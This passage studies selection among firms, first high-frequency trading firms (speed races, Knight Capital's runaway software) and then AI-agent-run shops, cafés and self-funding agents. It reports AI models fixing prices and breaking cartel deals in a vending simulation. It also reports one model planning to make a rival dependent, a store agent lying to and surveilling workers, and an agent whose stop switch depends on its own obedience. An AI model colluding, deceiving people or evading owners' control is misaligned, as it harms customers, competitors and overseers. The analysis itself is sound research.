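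Firms outside the five fastest earned an average of about 10,900 kronor a day from these stocks, after adjustments for differences in trading style. A place among the five fastest added about 15,500 kronor, and being the fastest of all added another 24,600, so the fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as one outside the top five. Once the calculation included a firm's rank, its reaction time in microseconds no longer had a clear effect. The fastest firms earned no more per krona traded than others did, but they earned more in total because they reached more of the profitable trades first.

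Skilled firms might be faster as well as better at trading. To separate the effect of speed from that of skill, Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to traders with computers in its data center. Firms that rose in the speed ranking improved their trading results more than firms that fell. This supports the view that speed itself improves results, but the comparison includes only seven cases.

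Successful firms also tended to stay successful. The correlation between a firm's relative revenue in one month and the next was about 0.63. Large firms tend to stay large in any industry, so this correlation could reflect size rather than skill. The Sharpe ratio, which divides a firm's average return by how much its returns vary, depends less on size, and its month-to-month correlation was higher, at 0.76. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain most of the differences between these firms, although it seemed to explain most of the differences in sales growth among new British businesses.

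Newcomers reacted more slowly than established firms, earned less in their first three months in a stock, and were more likely to stop trading it. In the first month, their chance of leaving on any given day was 1.4 percentage points higher. Over 21 trading days, about a quarter of them would leave because of that additional risk. But a firm that stopped trading one stock could continue in the other 24, so these exits don't mean that the firms closed.

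Revenue was about as concentrated as if three firms had split it equally, and this hardly changed over the five years. *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014) found a similar concentration among firms trading US stock index futures.

### Races that the industry can't win

When news makes a price out of date, several firms may notice at the same moment. The firm that posted the price tries to cancel its offer, while others try to trade at the old price. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins, even if it leads by only a microsecond, and the rest get nothing.

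This rule makes it rational for each firm to spend money that doesn't benefit the firms as a group. Suppose two equally fast firms each win half of a prize worth $100 million a year. If one spends $30 million a year on a faster link, it wins the whole prize and keeps $70 million instead of $50 million. The other firm now earns nothing, so it buys the same link. Each firm wins half the prize again but keeps only $20 million. Neither can cancel its link without losing its half of the prize, although both earned more before they bought the links.

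The Swedish records fit this explanation. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, but average revenue per firm didn't clearly rise. GETCO's rising costs fit it too, although its accounts don't show how much it spent on speed. Baron and colleagues found no clear trend in fixed costs at the firms whose accounts they examined, so GETCO may have been unusual.

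Ordinary trading data omit the losers of these races because an order that arrives too late doesn't appear in the list of current offers. Aquilina and colleagues therefore obtained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same price in the same share and some succeeded while others failed. The second trader also had to act too soon after the first to be responding to it.

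On average, each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The first winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message had reached the exchange after the first losing one, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed their order. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for the average FTSE 100 share but accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

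Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses in these races. Slow firms had little chance of winning, and luck partly decided which of the fastest firms won. The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimated from the London data that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined.

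Market makers charge other investors more to cover the losses they expect from races. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%. An exchange can do this by holding frequent batch auctions, in which it collects orders for a short interval and processes them together. If the interval is a tenth of a second, a lead of 5 microseconds matters only when news arrives in the last 5 microseconds of the interval, or about one time in 20,000, so traders have to compete mainly on price.

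Competition therefore rewards small advantages in speed partly because of a rule that exchanges could change. Market rules would also affect which advantages competition rewards among AI-run firms. If an online marketplace gave each job to the first firm that accepted it, firms would spend money on reaction time. If the marketplace collected bids for an hour instead, firms would have more reason to lower their prices or improve their work.

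### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August, its software lost more than $460 million. The following account comes from the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. The function split a customer's order into smaller orders and stopped when a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 its staff installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation signal. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no one else checked the work.

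When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server responded to the signal by running Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had unintentionally sold about $3.15 billion of others.

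People had chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. During the trading, technology staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders.

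The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Outside investors, including GETCO, invested within days, and Knight lost its independence in the merger the following year. Knight paid the fine in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

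Reserves offer less protection against a sudden loss like this than against the gradual losses in Dutta and Radner's model. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its software ran out of control. If losses had grown steadily, an automatic limit that stopped the orders after one minute would have saved about $450 million, far more than most firms could set aside for such an accident.

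An AI-run firm could fail in the same way if an update reactivated an old instruction. Copies of the firm would probably contain the same instruction, so a single update could ruin many of them at once.

### What competition selected

The evidence is strongest for relative speed, which raised revenue and probably helped firms stay in a market. But the population seems to have become faster mainly through adaptation. The five fastest firms in Sweden had an average reaction time of more than 1,280 microseconds in 2010, and by 2014 they had nearly caught up with the single fastest firm. New firms were usually slower than established ones, so the change more likely came from established firms buying better connections than from new firms replacing old ones.

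Some slower firms also survived. Only about half of the firms in Sweden reacted at close to the fastest speeds, and the average reaction time across all firms stayed at about 25 milliseconds. Some of the slower firms probably relied on better predictions instead, much as specialists survive beside large generalists.

Successful firms also tended to control risk carefully. Firms that let their positions grow large relative to their trading earned less. Virtu reported in its IPO filing that it had lost money on one day out of 1,238 days of trading. But a firm with large losses would be unlikely to go public, so Virtu may not be typical. American law has also required automated risk controls since 2011, so if every surviving firm has them, regulation may explain this as well as selection does.

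None of these studies compared the survival of firms with large and small reserves, so it is unknown whether large reserves helped. Trading firms may need them less than most businesses do. Virtu's trading profit in 2015 was about 62% of its owners' capital in the firm, so it could have replaced a substantial loss within a year or two, and Knight survived its loss by raising money from outside investors.

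Secrecy probably protects established firms. Baron and colleagues suggest that firms guard their methods closely and use employment contracts to stop staff from taking them to competitors. This could explain why newcomers struggle, but Baron and colleagues didn't measure the effect.

Little evidence suggests that competition favored growth for its own sake. KCG's trading revenue in 2015 was more than 50% higher than Virtu's, yet Virtu bought KCG two years later. GETCO had also been larger than Virtu. The fastest firms grew because they won more trades, and expanding without becoming faster would not have given a firm that advantage.

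None of these sources reports a trading firm that kept itself going against its owners' wishes. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, since the researchers were studying trading and the SEC safety controls. Knight's software was hard to stop only because staff didn't understand what was wrong. It had no means of resisting them, and it made the firm less likely to survive.

Trading firms have tried to preserve the conditions that make them profitable, but this self-perpetuation served their owners. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the few firms that gain from speed races have a strong incentive to keep the current market rules. In 2016 the head of an industry lobbying group called widespread profits from such races a myth.

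### Why trading firms are an imperfect guide

Human owners can take profits out of a high-frequency trading firm and close it when returns fall, so these firms provide no evidence about what happens when nobody can claim a firm's cash. They are also a poor guide to firms that can choose their own line of business, because a trading program performs a narrow task and it is usually clear within seconds whether a trade was profitable. An AI-run firm that sells on credit may wait months to find out whether a customer will pay.

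Trading is more heavily regulated than most markets. Brokers need licenses, and an exchange can disconnect a dangerous firm at once. AI-run firms that sold advice or software online might face few such controls, so traits that regulators keep rare in trading could become common among those firms.

Trading firms also don't reproduce by copying themselves. An owner could install the same program in a second company, but the copy would compete with the original for the same trades. In a race with a fixed prize, a hundred identical firms would earn no more in total than one. Selection can therefore make some trading firms larger and remove others, but it can't easily build up a trait over generations. AI-run firms would gain more from copying themselves in markets with many separate customers, such as bookkeeping for small businesses in different towns.

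The 16 firms in the Swedish study also traded at least 10 million kronor a day on 50 or more days. Another nine firms described themselves as high-frequency traders but fell below that threshold. They accounted for only 0.13% of the group's trading volume, so leaving them out hardly affects the revenue figures. But a study of mortality that left them out would miss more than a third of the firms, and probably those most likely to close. Regulators that can identify traders could follow every firm from its first trade to its last and compare its speed, risk limits and reserves with how long it survived.

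## Reports from businesses run by AI agents

Since 2025, a few companies have let AI agents hire staff, choose products and negotiate with suppliers. The Chinese games company NetDragon and the spirits maker Dictador had each appointed an "AI chief executive" in 2022, but people still made the major decisions at both, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*. The newer businesses come closer to being AI-run organizations, although much of the evidence about them comes from the companies that set them up.

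### Vending machines, a store and a café

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its AI model Claude run a small self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that Claude chose the stock and set the prices, while Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, handled the goods. Claude turned down $100 for a product worth $15, sold items below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Anthropic blamed most of these failures on limited tools and support.

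Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines, six language models and total sales of more than $14,000, or roughly $2,000 a machine before costs. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that they started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. Reporters had also manipulated the agent into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

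Andon Labs began a larger trial in the spring of 2026, when its founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna found contractors, chose the goods and interviewed job applicants. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Luna's scheduling mistakes closed the store for three days.

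By mid-September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the language model, according to a reporter quoted by Slashdot. If spending continued at about $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last until about the end of April 2027, but it may last longer because some of the early spending probably went on fitting out the shop.

Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna listed orders, art deals and schedule changes that no human had approved first, and said that it asked "the Board" for help with problems such as a broken checkout tool. The visiting reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. One clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. These accounts may partly describe different work, since a clerk sees the customers and the shelves but not the emails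 to suppliers. A dated log of who approved each decision would settle how much Luna decides.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Mona activates about every half hour to answer messages and make decisions. Mona handled permits and hiring, but it also bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove, a mistake quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

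PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in more than $4,000 in its first two weeks. Nearly a third of that came from two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes that other people could exchange for free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. In May, PBS reported total sales of more than $5,700, but less than $5,000 remained of a starting budget of over $21,000. Much of the budget had been spent on setting up the café.

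Interest had faded by November. Tuutti reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that Mona's token costs equaled or exceeded revenue on many days. Suppose nine customers spend $8 each, ingredients cost a third of that $72 in revenue, and tokens cost $72. The café then loses $24 before paying rent or wages.

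The café had under $5,000 in May and could hardly have paid its baristas until November from sales like these, so Andon Labs has almost certainly covered part of the cost. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the staff at the San Francisco store and guarantees their pay. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona told a visitor in June that the café had to make money to survive. Five months later, the café was still open even though it was still losing money on many days.

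### Businesses that people hand over to AI

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, buys existing businesses instead of opening new ones. Its system Steve-001, a network of AI agents, runs three small online businesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports the company's own early results. Monthly revenue at the first business rose 127.7%, and revenue at the second was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it. The third was too new to assess.

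These percentages are hard to interpret without the amounts. A rise of 127.7% could take a business from $400 a month to $911, or from $40,000 to about $91,000. Small online firms' revenue can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to who manages them. For example, TrustMRR's public revenue record *Stealth Company* shows one firm's revenue falling by 55.2% in its latest 30 days.

In its press release, Skyfall AI dates the growth at the first business to "the last quarter" but says Steve had been running it for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. The company says revenue at the second business has stabilized after five years of decline, which could be a real achievement even though revenue is 3% below its level at purchase. Skyfall AI gives no costs, so neither business is known to be profitable.

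At all three businesses, a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Before Steve acts, software checks the action against the owner's rules and allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, requires approval, or blocks it. An owner might let Steve refund up to $30 but decide on larger refunds herself. This arrangement is closer to delegated operations than to an AI-run firm. NextView, an investor in Skyfall, had described a broader role for the AI, in which people would sign legal papers, set up the first systems and file taxes while the AI handled everything else.

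Buying a firm also brings customers and suppliers, which Andon Labs' store had to find for itself. If Skyfall's businesses do better than the store, the inherited customers could be the reason just as easily as Steve's management. Skyfall has announced $2 million to buy five more start-ups. Rocketable has a similar plan. Its founder bought a small, profitable software business in 2023 and began automating it with language models, according to the company's page at Y Combinator. AI-run firms could therefore become more common even if few new firms open, as owners sell human-run firms to companies like these.

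Polsia is a service whose agents run operations for small firms. Its clients could eventually be useful for ecologists to study, because many owners with different aims would be using similar agents. But an owner who pays for the service from her own savings can keep a firm open without any customers, so a list of active clients would not show how many support themselves.

In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a company, HurumoAI, with AI agents. The agents invented facts, and LinkedIn banned them. The ban is an example of outsiders filtering AI-run firms. It deprived HurumoAI of a means of publicity but did not close the company.

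### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs also tests models on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

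Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in early 2026, according to Futurism. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure isn't directly comparable with the $8,000 or the $63,000 because the three machines competed on the same street.

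Models that make money in the simulation may still fail in a shop. The simulation provides customers, but the reporter found the San Francisco store empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. Choosing goods that people want to buy may also be harder than keeping a machine full of popular drinks.

Vending-Bench is more useful for comparing how models behave. In the August test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 tried to fix prices when competing with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, neither of which started such a scheme. In separate simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Firms given the same task can therefore behave differently if they run on different models.

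The same results suggest that these traits may not last. Opus 4.8 had largely dropped the deceptive and power-seeking tactics of some earlier Claude models, but they returned in Fable 5. If an owner had upgraded a firm from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the firm might have started fixing prices even though nobody had changed its instructions.

In one run of a simulation, Fable 5 planned to supply a competitor and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship". Dependent customers can make a firm harder to close, so a tactic an agent adopts for profit could also help its firm persist. But this is a single incident, and nobody tried to close the firm.

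### The break-even condition

Most of these businesses rely on a sponsor. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding if its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs over some period, such as a week:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(fees) + C(retries)

E[R] is expected revenue. The costs come from running the language model, using outside software, renting servers, making payments, and redoing failed work. A shop also has to pay for stock, rent and wages.

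Under this condition, whether an agent supports itself depends on its prices and costs as well as its success rate. For example, an agent might attempt two jobs a day for customers who pay only for finished work. Each attempt costs $3.50 in model use and tools, a server costs $2 a day, and processing each payment costs $0.30. If the agent charges $20 a job, it breaks even when it completes 23% of its jobs. If competition pushes the price down to $5, it has to complete 96% to break even.

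Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of complete freelance projects. In the example, an agent with that success rate would have to charge about $180 a job. The 2.5% figure dates from 2025 and probably understates what current agents can do. More recently, however, the San Francisco store has failed to earn enough to pay for its models, and so has the café on many days.

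Reports of revenue often omit costs. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that its developer says can run for about a dollar an hour. Running that model continuously would cost about $168 a week, leaving about $32 of the $200 for other costs. The revenue and the running cost come from different systems, so this surplus is hypothetical.

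Dutta and Radner's formula implies that breaking even on average isn't enough for an agent to last indefinitely. Reproduction also requires a surplus. If a new agent needs $200 to start and agents last an average of 100 days, each agent has to set aside more than $2 a day after costs for the population to grow from its own earnings.

Qu and colleagues distinguish four levels of independence. Agents at the first level depend on a sponsor's accounts and money. At the second, they pay their own costs, but a hosting company can still stop them. Agents at the third level can continue elsewhere through copies, and those at the fourth can also revise their own methods when conditions change. Andon Labs' store and café are at the first level. Steve is too, because Skyfall provides its accounts and permissions, although it can already revise its own code, which is a fourth-level ability.

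### Agents meant to fund themselves

Conway's Automaton, released in February 2026, is a direct attempt to reach the higher levels. Its developers built it to stop when it can't pay for its own operation and to copy itself when it can. Unlike the servers in EternalSeedBox, an Automaton is an AI agent that has to find its own way to earn money.

The design would expose Automatons to selection if their owners didn't intervene, because those that earned more would last longer and could make more copies of themselves. But an Automaton becomes a sponsored agent again when its owner tops up its funds, and a rule for copying doesn't show that any Automaton has earned enough to copy itself. There seems to be no independent count of how many cover their costs, so the project is better evidence of what people are trying to build than of what survives.

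*A business with nobody at the desk* is Running Unattended's public log of a firm whose agent, Tally, received $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. The firm sells a $39 guide to running a similar agent, so it would need 257 sales to reach that target. By the end of the second day, it had attracted 24 visitors and earned nothing.

Two days are too few to judge it. But the agent also found another AI-run business that sold similar guides and still reported no revenue after about 200 days. A firm can only last that long without income if its costs are close to zero or somebody else pays them. This business seems to survive because nobody has bothered to shut it down, although its owner may be following it closely.

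Tally's guide contains 14 template files, including the agent's operating rules and a system for storing its memory. Anyone who buys it can start a similar firm, whether or not Tally's firm ever makes money. Andon Labs has opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform behind its own businesses, so that other people can hand companies over to agents. In both cases, founders would be copying designs that hadn't yet proved profitable, perhaps because they are famous or easy to install.

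### How close they are to a population

These businesses hardly form a population yet. A café in Stockholm doesn't compete for customers with a gift shop in San Francisco, and neither competes with Skyfall's software businesses. The two sellers of agent guides come closer, since they offer similar products to the same online audience, but neither had reported a sale.

The table scores the main cases on Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and on who can end them.

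| Case | Variation | Inheritance | Do successful firms get copied more? | Do losses close them? | Who decides on closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs' shops | Different trades and models | Shared platform | No sign of it | Not the store or café so far | Andon Labs |
| Skyfall's businesses | Different products and customers | Shared system | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Human owner |
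| Running Unattended | One firm | Templates for sale | No copies reported | Small fixed budget | Human owner |
| Conway's Automaton | Possible between copies | Part of the design | Intended | Intended | Owner, host or lack of funds |

The Andon Labs shops vary and have a means of inheritance, but losses don't determine which shops continue or how many more open. The company opened the San Francisco store after the Wall Street Journal's kiosk went broke, and the café only days after the store. It founded the shops to learn how agents behave, so even a failure could be a reason to start another.

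Selection may act on Andon Labs itself, which needs investors and clients. An unprofitable café that attracts journalists could be worth its losses to the company as advertising. On this view, the organization that has to survive is the human-run research company, and its AI-run shops are among its products.

Outside money doesn't always protect a firm from selection. Many human-run start-ups also lose money for years, but their investors expect a return and will eventually stop paying if none seems likely. Skyfall is closer to this case, since its investors are betting that Steve can make businesses more valuable. If Skyfall sold the businesses that did badly and bought more like those that did well, selection among them would begin. For now, Skyfall is also changing Steve while running the businesses. When two of Steve's agents kept passing a website update back and forth, Steve changed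 its own rules to have a coordinating agent settle such conflicts. If all the businesses received this change, it would spread by adaptation, without any firm closing.

The records contain little evidence about resistance to closure. Sponsors can stop paying for the Andon Labs shops, and Skyfall's owner controls what Steve may do. Control is weaker in Running Unattended, where, according to its log, the agent is stopped by an instruction in a file, which works in the cloud only because the agent obeys it. The prepaid card and restricted access to accounts limit the agent more firmly. None of these sources reports a business resisting an owner's order to close, but few owners seem to have tried to close one.

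### A register of foundings and failures

To measure selection, researchers would need a register that includes every AI-run organization in a market from its first day, even if it never makes a sale. For each organization, the register would need to show who makes the strategic decisions, which model and template it uses, and which earlier organization the template came from. It would also need to list customers' payments separately from sponsors' money and, for each closure, give the date, the reason and who decided on it.

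It is unclear whether anyone keeps such a register, but some public records contain parts of it. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes the San Francisco store. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists the store because Luna made false statements, watched employees and mistakenly tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan. The monitor would not include a firm that ran out of money after three weeks without causing an incident.

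TrustMRR publishes revenue that payment companies have verified, which is more reliable than a founder's own claims. According to its record there, the firm whose revenue halved had total sales of $2,538 over twelve months. But readers can't tell from verified revenue what a firm's costs are or whether an AI makes its decisions.

Skyfall AI plans public dashboards that show each business's goals, results and decisions, along with changes to Steve. The dashboards could provide the dated history of changes needed to test structural inertia. However, the businesses will be anonymous and Skyfall controls the data, so outsiders may not notice if it removes a failed business.

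Many failures could also go unannounced. As noted in Tally's log, an agent that has stopped running can't report it. Its website may stay online and its company may remain registered for years. The register's staff would therefore have to contact each firm regularly or check for recent payments, and decide in advance how many months of silence count as a closure.

Researchers would need many more firms than the published reports cover to test whether a trait helps firms survive. If a trait halved yearly mortality from 20% to 10%, they would need to follow about 200 firms with the trait and 200 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Andon Labs and Skyfall have reported on about a dozen real businesses between them.

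Platforms such as Polsia and Pion could supply larger samples, because they can record when a client's agents start, change and stop. They would have to share the records of failed clients as well as successful ones. Researchers would also have to follow clients that move to another platform, since otherwise they could count a healthy firm that switched as a failed one.
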